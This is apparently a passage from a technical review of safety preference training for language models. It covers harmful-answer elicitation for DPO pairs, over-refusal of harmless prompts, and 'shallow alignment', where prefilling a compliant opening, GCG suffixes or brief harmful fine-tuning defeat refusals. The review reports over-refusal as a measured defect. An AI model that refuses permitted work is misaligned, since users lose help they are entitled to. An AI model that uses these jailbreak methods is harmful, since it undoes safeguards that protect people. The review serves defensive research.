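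| Source of rejected answers | Alpaca, HH-RLHF prompts | Alpaca, new benchmarks | Mistral, HH-RLHF prompts | Mistral, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 10.1% | 46.8% | 16.6% | 41.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.1% | 40.1% | 12.9% | 20.7% |
| Emulated Disalignment | 0.5% | 14.5% | 19.4% | 49.2% |
| Refusal (an elicitation method) | 0.5% | 16.2% | Not available | Not available |
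| RAAI | 0.5% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

For Alpaca, three of the methods look identical on held-out prompts from the training dataset and differ only on the new benchmarks, so a developer who tested only on the held-out prompts would miss the difference.

The quality of the elicited text may explain part of it. According to Chae and colleagues, GPTFuzzer tends to produce theatrical answers, and Emulated Disalignment often produces broken or unfinished sentences. If the rejected answers are ungrammatical, a model can learn to prefer fluent text without learning to refuse. After training on Emulated Disalignment's answers, Mistral was more likely to give harmful responses than before, which would fit this explanation.

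The number of usable pairs is another possible cause. GPTFuzzer and RAAI elicited harmful answers from Mistral at similar average rates, 59.0 and 59.7 percent, and produced similarly safe models. Emulated Disalignment succeeded only 28.7 percent of the time. Because the classifier discards failed attempts, the methods may have left very different numbers of pairs. Separating the effect of quality from that of quantity would require the same prompts and the same number of surviving pairs for every method.

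Chae and colleagues left Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 out of the training experiments because they were already so safe that further gains would be hard to see. But such models are the main reason to elicit harmful answers. Mistral answered about a quarter of the harmful prompts without elicitation, so ordinary sampling could have supplied many of its rejected answers. The experiment did not test rejected answers sampled this way or harmful answers from another model. It therefore shows that some elicitation methods are more useful than others, but not that elicited answers are better than these alternatives.

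Training changed scores on three general benchmarks by at most 0.2 points. These results are not enough to support Chae and colleagues' conclusion that their method avoids the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness, because none of the benchmarks measures needless refusals. Every training prompt was harmful and every chosen answer was a refusal, so the pairs included no harmless requests that the model should answer. An increase in needless refusals would not be surprising, and XSTest or OR-Bench could have detected it.

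### Eliciting bad reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train this reasoning too. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) presents AIDSAFE, a method in which several copies of a large model discuss a request, apply a list of safety policies and revise one another's reasoning. Another copy then removes repetitive or misleading steps. This produces examples for supervised fine-tuning, each with reasoning and a final answer.

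To build preference pairs, the researchers sampled several responses from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model to each of 3,000 new prompts from BeaverTails, then used a safety classifier to choose the best and worst. A grader model found almost no difference in how well the chosen and rejected reasoning followed the safety policies. The rejected responses had lower classifier scores but were still good, so the pairs lacked bad samples.

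They therefore elicited the rejected reasoning. A second model, which they call an "ear-whisperer", supplies misleading beliefs that lead the model to reason towards a policy violation. The chosen reasoning is an ordinary sample from the fine-tuned model, whose reasoning was already good. As intended, the grader measured a far larger gap in policy adherence between the chosen and rejected reasoning in these pairs than in the sampled pairs.

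The study's main safety results come from supervised fine-tuning on the multi-agent reasoning, before any preference pairs were used. They therefore don't measure the value of the elicited reasoning, but they show how much the content of off-policy data matters. The table compares models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on existing safe answers without reasoning, and after fine-tuning on AIDSAFE's examples. WildChat supplied real unsafe prompts, and the jailbreak test used StrongREJECT prompts.

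| Model | Fine-tuning data | Safe on WildChat | Safe under jailbreaks | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 31.0% | 51.1% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Existing answers | 33.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | AIDSAFE | 86.0% | 94.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 95.5% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Existing answers | 59.4% | 59.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIDSAFE | 96.5% | 95.4% | 6.4% |

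Other models wrote both sets of examples, but one set made Qwen much less safe and the other set made it far more resistant to jailbreaks. Avoiding all off-policy text would therefore exclude useful data along with the harmful data. Along with the safety gains, over-refusal rose from about 1 percent to between 6 and 8 percent with AIDSAFE.

Kumarage and colleagues warn that the ear-whisperer works less well on a model with strong safety training, because such a model resists the misleading beliefs. RAAI's results on Llama-3.1 suggest that other methods can still elicit harmful answers, but elicitation is likely to become harder as models improve. A developer whose model resists every method would have to use another model's harmful answers. Taking the safe answers from that model too would keep the pairs matched. The original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are matched in this way, and they gave a much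 lower ASR than any of Wang and colleagues' mismatched sets.

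## Refusals as rejected responses and the effect on over-refusal

In most of the pairs described so far, the chosen response refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. To prevent over-refusal, developers can add pairs with harmless prompts, in which the chosen response is helpful and the rejected one is a needless refusal.

### Why one-sided pairs favour refusing everything

The four invented pairs below show the difference.

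| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| How to get into a neighbour's shed unnoticed | Refuses | Gives a method |
| How to take a locked bicycle from outside a shop | Refuses | Gives a method |
| How to get into one's own shed after losing the key | Gives a method | Refuses |
| How to remove a rusted lock from one's own bicycle | Gives a method | Refuses |

If the developer uses only the two harmful prompts, the rule "prefer the refusal" gets every pair right, so the model can fit them without using the prompt. With all four pairs, that rule is right only half the time, and so is "refuse anything about locks". The model has to learn that ownership of the shed or the bicycle matters.

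This works only if the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. If the harmless prompts were about cooking, the model could get all four pairs right by refusing every request about locks, including those from people who had lost their keys.

A simplified calculation shows how the mix of pairs could matter. Suppose every answer is either a refusal or compliance, and training can only change the log-odds of refusing (the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying) by the same amount $b$ on every prompt. If a share $q$ of the pairs has a rejected refusal, the average DPO loss is

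$$L = -(1-q)\log\sigma(\beta b) - q\log\sigma(-\beta b)$$

and its minimum is at

$$b = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

When $q$ is 0, there is no minimum, and refusals keep getting more likely on every prompt. When $q$ is 0.5, the two kinds of pair cancel and $b$ is 0. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $q = 0.1$, $b$ is about 22, so the model would refuse almost everything. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because real models can tell prompts apart and developers usually stop training well before the minimum. Even so, a few rejected refusals probably won't reduce over-refusal much unless the model learns to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones.

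### What one-sided training does in practice

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used only harmful prompts in their main experiments. They collected 2,949 harmful requests and rewrote them in about 20 jailbreak styles. Before training each model, they kept the training prompts it answered unsafely and used those answers as the rejected responses. Two other models, instructed to respond as safely as possible, wrote the chosen responses. This gave 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model.

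DPO on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models that had already been through safety training lowered their attack success rate by 10 to 30 points on topics and attack styles absent from the training data, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Most of the reduction came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which kept improving as the data grew.

Refusal rates on OR-Bench's harmless prompts stayed fairly stable in three of the four models but rose above 20 percent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with nearly 4,000 pairs. That model was also the safest of the four after training. The researchers used a learning rate ten times higher for the two large models than for the small ones. This may have contributed to the increase, but the large Qwen model had the same learning rate and did not start refusing more.

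They then trained two of the models on much larger datasets. With 50,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused up to 35 percent of OR-Bench's full set and 70 percent of its hard subset. The large Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000. The extra examples came from other datasets and were unlabelled, so the quality of the data changed along with the amount. The refusal counts are also rough because they come from a keyword search that includes common phrases such as "I do not".

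One-sided preference pairs therefore don't always cause over-refusal, at least in models that have already learned to answer ordinary requests. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone causes it much more consistently. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested this on five models that can write Arabic. Three refused more than 80 percent of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. The data has the same flaw as one-sided pairs, since refusing is always correct.

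### Training against a model's needless refusals

Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) give an early example of using needless refusals as rejected responses in *POROver*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model that they had fine-tuned on GPT-4o's responses to general instructions and its 20,000 safe responses to harmful instructions. The model was very safe but refused 45.2 percent of OR-Bench's harmless test prompts.

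Among the rest of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, they found 2,013 more that the model refused. For each prompt, the rejected response was the model's own refusal, and the chosen response was the most helpful of up to eight GPT-4o answers. They added 166 harmful prompts for which GPT-4o had written both a clearly safe and a clearly unsafe answer, then trained the model with DPO.

| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
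|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | 45.2% | 15.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Harmful prompts with no unsafe content in the answer, OR-Bench | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| Harmful prompts with no unsafe content in the answer, XSTest | 100% | 100% |

The safety measure comes from OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which Karaman and colleagues list among earlier studies that used reinforcement learning to improve safety and reduce over-refusal.

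The large improvement is on prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, although the researchers removed the test prompts before training. On XSTest, which comes from a different source, the improvement is three prompts out of 250. The model had little room to improve there, so it is hard to say how well the training generalises.

In about 92 percent of the pairs, the rejected response is a refusal. In the simplified calculation, this mix would make the model comply more with every prompt, including harmful ones. The measured loss of safety was about four prompts out of 655, which suggests that the model could already distinguish most harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the harmful test prompts were plain requests, and the loss might have been larger on jailbreak prompts.

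Karaman and colleagues tuned a threshold on the safety scores to set how many harmful pairs to include. Their main results cover only the threshold they selected. Results for the other thresholds would show how the share of rejected refusals affects both safety and over-refusal.

### Does the rejected refusal make the difference?

Zbib and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of rejected refusals. After supervised fine-tuning on a mix of helpful answers and refusals, they ran DPO on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the chosen response was always a refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer. For harmless prompts, one version of the data paired two helpful answers, and the other paired a chosen helpful answer with a rejected refusal. The table shows the results for the version with rejected refusals.

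| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before DPO | After DPO | Harmful prompts refused, before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

Penalising refusals on harmless prompts can weaken refusal of harmful ones. Refusal of harmful prompts fell in three of the four models, even though half the pairs trained them to refuse such prompts. In ALLaM it fell by about four points, while performance on harmless prompts barely improved. Llama, the fourth model, became more likely to refuse both kinds of prompt, so equal numbers of harmful and harmless pairs don't guarantee a balanced result.

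A fall in refusals of harmful prompts overstates the fall in safety. Annotators examined 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt and found 25 of them harmful. The other 19 were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections.

The paper also describes two Llama runs with the version that paired two helpful answers. One refused 29.5 percent of harmless prompts and the other 74.8 percent. The two runs had different labels for data order, but the software reshuffled the examples, so order may not explain the gap. The run with rejected refusals refused 31.3 percent, close to the lower of these two rates. Because runs of the same design varied so much, a single run of each design can't show whether the rejected refusals helped.

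### Choosing harmless prompts close to the boundary

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, look for harmless prompts that a particular model is likely to mistake for harmful ones. Like OR-Bench's developers, they have a model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still look suspicious. From the target model's hidden embeddings, they compute the average difference between harmless prompts that several models refuse and harmful prompts. Call this direction $v$, scaled to length 1. For a harmless prompt with embedding $h$, rewritten from a harmful prompt with embedding $h_0$, the score is

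$$\frac{(h - h_0)\cdot v}{\lVert h - h_0\rVert}$$

after a step that reduces the number of dimensions. A high score means that the rewrite moved the prompt towards the kind that models tend to refuse needlessly. According to Pan, Tong and colleagues, selecting prompts this way makes training against over-refusal more effective. They also found that many of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts have embeddings close to those of plainly harmless ones, and models seldom refuse them. Karaman and colleagues avoided this problem more simply, by keeping only prompts that their model had refused.

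Training on harmless prompts that are closer to the harmful ones may also raise the attack success rate (ASR). *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to treat particular words or phrases as cues to refuse. When the harmless training data was less similar to the harmful data, the model refused more harmless prompts but had a lower ASR. Similarly, in the invented example, a model that refuses anything about locks is unhelpful but will not explain how to steal a bicycle.

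Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend leaving harmless data out of safety training. They mixed their harmful pairs with a general preference dataset in several proportions, and ASR was worse in every mixture. But general preference pairs mostly compare better and worse attempts to help, so they are a poor substitute for pairs with rejected refusals. The researchers report only ASR for these mixtures, so it is unclear whether the general data reduced over-refusal.

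### Rejected refusals in Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a chatbot with 31.6 billion parameters, released in December 2025. The safety pairs used to train its reward model include both unsafe responses and refusals as rejected responses. For harmful prompts, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. NVIDIA obtained the unsafe responses by applying jailbreak templates or by sending the plain prompt and using a classifier to find harmful outputs. For safe prompts, the chosen response is an ordinary answer that passes the classifier, and the rejected one is a refusal that a model wrote when prompted with a refusal template.

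Five open models wrote candidates for every prompt. After filtering, NVIDIA picked one chosen and one rejected response at random from those that remained. As with Wang and colleagues' pool of eleven models, knowing which model wrote a response is only a weak clue to its label. But the templates could also leave clues. Refusals that models are told to write may be blunter than the needless refusals they produce by themselves, and a reward model trained on blunt refusals could miss evasive answers that stop short of refusing. Karaman and colleagues' pairs don't have this weakness, because their rejected refusals are the model's own mistakes.

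The reward model is itself a large language model. It reads two responses, reasons about them in writing, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and gives a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning, using the reward

$$R = -10\,F - \lvert P_1 - G_1\rvert - \lvert P_2 - G_2\rvert - \lvert P_r - G_r\rvert$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise, each $P$ is a predicted score or ranking, and each $G$ is the correct one. Suppose the correct scores are 5 for a helpful answer and 1 for a needless refusal. A reward model that predicts 4 and 3 and gets the ranking wrong by one step receives a reward of −4.

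The chatbot then writes 16 responses to each prompt and learns from their scores. A second part of its reward favours short responses, which gives refusals an advantage. This part can separate the shortest and longest responses to a prompt by up to 1 point, half for the reasoning and half for the answer. The reward model therefore has to penalise needless refusals by more than they gain from being short.

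The reward model improved on two public benchmarks during training, but its data also included two general preference datasets. NVIDIA's main results table for the finished chatbot includes no test of safety or over-refusal, so the effect of the rejected refusals is unknown.

### A harmful and a harmless request in one prompt

A model trained on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts can still refuse or answer each prompt as a whole. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead put both kinds of request into the same prompt in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*.

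They argue that a purely harmful prompt limits how helpful a safe answer can be. When they sampled a model's answers to such prompts, more than 30 percent received the lowest helpfulness score, and taking 64 samples instead of 16 did not raise the best scores.

Their method, called MORA, builds each pair in four steps:

1. It takes a harmful prompt on which the model's average helpfulness score is below 3.5 and adds an unrelated harmless request.
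2. A language model combines the two in four different ways, with the harmful request first about half the time.
3. The model to be trained answers each version eight times. MORA drops a version if all eight answers are safe or all eight are unsafe.
4. Among the remaining versions, it keeps the one with the largest gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe answer, as scored by a reward model. These become the chosen and rejected responses.

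In one of their examples, the user asks how to get a legally parked car towed because it occupies a convenient spot, then asks which distortions people look for in a cognitive behavioural therapy exercise. A good response declines to help with the car and answers the question about therapy.

The rejected response in a MORA pair is always unsafe, so it can't be a blanket refusal. Instead, the chosen response discourages the model from refusing everything. It usually answers the harmless request because the reward model scores such answers higher. A typical rejected response may answer the harmless request too, and then the two responses differ mainly in how they handle the harmful one.

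Huang and colleagues created 5,856 of these pairs and used them in place of ordinary safety data, alongside general helpfulness data. The table shows results for a Llama 3 model trained on the pairs and the helpfulness data together.

| Training | Harmless answers, AdvBench | Helpfulness win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO with ordinary safety pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% |
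| MO-ODPO, a method that samples new pairs during training | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| DPO with MORA's pairs | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA's pairs produced better results than ordinary pairs on both helpfulness and safety, but safety training still made the model less helpful. A model trained for helpfulness alone had a win rate of 77.2 percent. Safety training afterwards lowered this to 62.4 percent with ordinary pairs and 64.4 percent with MORA's. The difference in safety was larger, with 75.1 percent of answers harmless after training on ordinary pairs and 99.8 percent after training on MORA's.

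The comparison changes the prompts, both responses and how they are selected, so the mixed prompts may not account for all of the improvement. Llama Guard 3 also helped select the training pairs and then judged the results, which could favour MORA. AlpacaEval consists of general requests, and a higher win rate can come from better answers as well as fewer refusals. The paper includes no over-refusal test such as XSTest or OR-Bench.

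### Better and worse refusals

A refusal can also be the right decision but badly written. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), recent research on safety training has moved from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. A developer could train for this by using a curt or judgmental refusal as the rejected response and a refusal that explains the problem as the preferred one. But both responses would then be refusals, and training on such pairs made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less.

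*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) examines which parts of a refusal cause over-refusal. The study used supervised fine-tuning, so its results concern what a chosen response should contain. Kim and Kim split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals between models. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

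| Refusals in the training data | Harmful prompts answered, AdvBench | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, OKTest | Average failure rate, four jailbreak benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement only | 3% | 48% | 44% | 25% |
| Stock statement, then explanation | 2% | 39% | 41% | 21% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% | 60% | 20% |

Adding an explanation after the stock statement slightly increased over-refusal, while removing the statement greatly reduced it. Moving the statement from the start of the refusal to the end raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 39 to 60 percent. The stock opening therefore seems to contribute more to over-refusal than the lack of an explanation does. A preference pair in which the rejected response is a curt refusal and the chosen response is a longer one with the same opening might do little to reduce over-refusal.

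The model answered 80 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts when the explanation named the harmful act, compared with 66 percent when the explanation used only a phrase like "this kind of behavior." This supports the suspicion that Bilibili's human-written refusals caused trouble partly because they would fit any prompt.

Removing the stock statement slightly raised the share of harmful prompts answered on one test, from 2 to 6 percent. The study did not measure tone. In Kim and Kim's example, the model responds to a question about blowing up a house by saying that doing so is highly illegal and dangerous and that the user should follow the law. Some users would find that more judgmental than a short apology.

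*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference pairs. It argues that many DPO datasets reinforce a narrow style of refusal unlike the model's usual writing. Its method samples several responses from the model and favours those that are safe, helpful and natural for that model. If none of the samples is safe, it discards the prompt, so the model gets no preference training on the requests it handles worst.

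## Why safety training concentrates on the first tokens

The stock opening of a refusal contributes to over-refusal, and it is also much of what stops harmful answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the paper that introduced the term "shallow alignment", reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to the HEx-PHI prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7 percent of its answers with "I am unable".

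### What a refusal opening does to a base model

The researchers tested these openings on base models, which are trained on bulk text but have had no safety training. They started each answer with a refusal phrase, let the model continue, and used GPT-4 to judge the result. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI prompts that led to a harmful answer.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
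|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model is trained on text that includes many refusals, so it can already continue a refusal once one has begun. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its responses.

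To find out whether real safety training does this, the researchers compared chat models with their base models at each position $k$ of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

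The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 generated the 330 harmful answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token almost as the base model would.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so lowering one of them is enough to make the whole response rare. Suppose training cuts the probability of opening with "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.0001. Every answer that starts with "Sure" becomes 5,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens stay the same. An attacker who supplies the word "Sure" skips the only factor that training changed. Prefilling Llama-2-7B-Chat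 with 5 tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate (ASR) from about zero to 42.1 percent. With 40 tokens the ASR was 57.0 percent, so most of the increase came from the first 5.

The same weakness makes safety training easy to undo. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six gradient steps, with the largest changes in the first few tokens. The researchers then repeated this kind of attack with a loss that strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalised later ones. The ASR reached 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than the divergence curves because it tests the effect of limiting changes to the early tokens. The published conference version adds that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability.

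### Training on recovery examples

If the problem is that models never learn what to do after a harmful opening, developers can show them. A recovery example consists of a harmful prompt $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. Training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

The harmful text is only context, and the loss covers only the refusal that follows. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* describes fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such triplets. Half the time $k$ was 0, giving an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's other abilities, the researchers also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers.

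| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench prompts | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI prompts | 54.9% | 11.3% |

GCG is an automated search for a string of tokens that, when added to the prompt, makes the model start by agreeing. The last attack samples many answers with different randomness settings. Both differ from the training examples, so the improvement extends beyond the exact situation the model practised. The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's safety training.

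### What later measurements confirmed and revised

Newer models show the same pattern. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model, token by token, with a safety teacher, the model that supplies its training signal. The divergence between them spikes within the first 10 tokens and fades after position 30. The two differ widely on words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". *SafeSteer* (2026) gives less direct evidence from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its method identifies safety-related tokens from model-written text, and it failed badly when the unmodified model wrote that text. The paper attributes the failure to the model's inability to keep refusing at deeper positions.

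The pattern changes when a model has to think before it answers. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess a request in writing, commit to a decision and then reply. The change from training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and fades during the reply. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, reports high divergence throughout the reasoning and final answer on harmful prompts, and low divergence on general prompts.

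Safety training therefore often produces shallow alignment, but this is avoidable. The ShallowDefend result also suggests that the early positions matter because they determine whether an ordinary chatbot complies.

### Expected harm as tokens arrive

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this idea into a theorem. The analysis treats harm as a score from 0 to 1 for a complete answer, and tracks how the expected score changes as the model writes:

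$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

The expectation covers all the ways the model might finish the answer. Before the next token arrives, the average of its possible effects on $h_t$ is zero, because the current estimate already takes every possibility into account. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the average squared change:

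$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

These amounts add up to the total variance of harm across the model's answers.

Suppose a model opens with compliance 20 percent of the time and refuses otherwise. Refusals are never harmful. Half of the compliant answers are harmful, and the second token settles which half an answer belongs to. Expected harm starts at 0.1. After the first token it is either 0, with probability 0.8, or 0.5, with probability 0.2. After the second token, a compliant answer has an expected harm of 0 or 1. So

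$$I_1 = 0.8\,(0 - 0.1)^2 + 0.2\,(0.5 - 0.1)^2 = 0.04$$

$$I_2 = 0.2\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.5)^2\right] = 0.05$$

The sum is 0.09, which matches the variance of an outcome with probability 0.1 ($0.1 \times 0.9$). Harm information is zero from the third token onwards. Under the theory, training acts where the model's choice of token still affects harm. The first token doesn't always matter most, since here the second carries slightly more harm information.

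The link to training comes from the gradient of expected harm, which Young shows is a sum over positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance depends on how expected harm differs among the possible next tokens. If some tokens lead to more harm than others, training lowers the probability of the worse ones. If they all lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to the gradient. Young calls the last position that affects harm the harm horizon, which is the second token in the example. Before the horizon, the gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, so positions with little harm information get a weak signal.

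Whether harm is "settled" depends on how the model usually behaves as well as on the text. A model could stop giving harmful instructions at token 50 and refuse to continue. But if it never does this, reinforcement learning has no examples where stopping reduced harm, and so can't reward it.

The example also shows how training can reduce the signal at a position that still matters. Suppose the model learns to open with compliance only 2 percent of the time, and everything after that opening stays the same. Then $I_2$ falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The second token matters as much as before once the model has opened with compliance, but that now happens a tenth as often. An attacker can make it happen every time by prefilling a compliant opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* gives a similar explanation informally, noting that a model that nearly always opens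 with a refusal receives almost no penalty for what it would write after a harmful opening.

Young's remedy is a penalty for failing to switch to a refusal after harmful text, applied at every position. For positions past the horizon, the ideal solution adds a constant to the log-odds of recovery:

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model's chance of starting a refusal at that point, $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, sets how quickly the penalty fades with depth. With $p_0 = 0.01$, $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the chance of recovery rises to about 60 percent at every position. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the chance at token 100 is only about 6 percent. The formula helps explain why recovery examples work, although it assumes that a model can adjust each position freely.

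Real models use the same parameters at every position, so training that changes the first token's prediction also changes predictions for later tokens. Young shows that this can make a model diverge from the base model past the harm horizon without making recovery any more likely. A divergence curve like the one in *SAVeR²* is therefore weaker evidence of deep safety than a test of whether the model recovers from harmful text.

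Young counts DPO among the methods this framework covers, but the gradient result does not apply to it directly. The result describes expected harm over the model's own samples, as in reinforcement learning, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset does not average over those samples. If the rejected response is a page of instructions for forcing a lock, the loss includes every token on the page, even if the model would never write it or the first line already determines that the answer is harmful.

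### Predictable tokens carry little gradient

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give an explanation that does cover DPO. They start from what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction a response has already taken. After the first few words of a refusal or a harmful answer, the rest is easy to predict. In the strict form of their assumption, the base model gives each later token in the training data a probability above $1 - \epsilon$.

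A token that the model already expects teaches it little. Before turning its predictions into probabilities, the model gives every token a score, and the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is

$$1 - \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The slope is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.95 at a probability of 0.05, which is plausible for the first word of a refusal in a base model. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient from each later token is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$, where $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to the parameters. Since DPO's gradient is a weighted difference between the chosen and rejected log-probability gradients, the bound applies to the later tokens of both responses. Training therefore mainly changes the probabilities of the early tokens. The later ones stay predictable, so the next step has the same imbalance.

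The measurements support a much weaker version of the claim. When Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful prompts, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They reasonably call this high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible. But at $\epsilon = 0.5$ their bound is $2C$, no better than the limit for any token. The slope at a probability of 0.5 is also 0.5, so later tokens still have a substantial gradient. The proof for many training steps adds a cap on the learning rate that keeps the total change small, and a long DPO run may exceed it. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow alignment, but these numbers don't show that it is the main cause.

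### Three kinds of refusal data

Lyu and colleagues also compared three training sets for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first had plain refusals of harmful prompts. In the second, each refusal followed the opening of a harmful answer, as in the recovery examples above. In the third, harmful text interrupted a refusal, and the model had to return to refusing. For each example in the third set, they tried 32 places to interrupt the refusal and kept the one where the current model was most likely to continue the harmful text.

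They tested the models by placing harmful text either at the start of the response or partway through a refusal. The ranges below cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens, and ASR rose with passage length in every row.

| Training examples | ASR, harmful text at the start | ASR, harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
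| Refusal after an interruption | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

The first row is a control that the original recovery experiment lacked. More training on plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable, so the benefit of recovery examples comes from the harmful context and not just from additional safety data.

The second row shows that depth is only part of the problem. A model that had learned to recover from a harmful opening was still fairly easy to redirect after it had written part of a refusal. Training on interruptions handled both cases in Llama-2, and its advantage on interrupted refusals also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. But in Gemma, the same training was worse against harmful openings, with an ASR of 13.8 to 29.2 percent compared with 7.1 to 22.6 percent.

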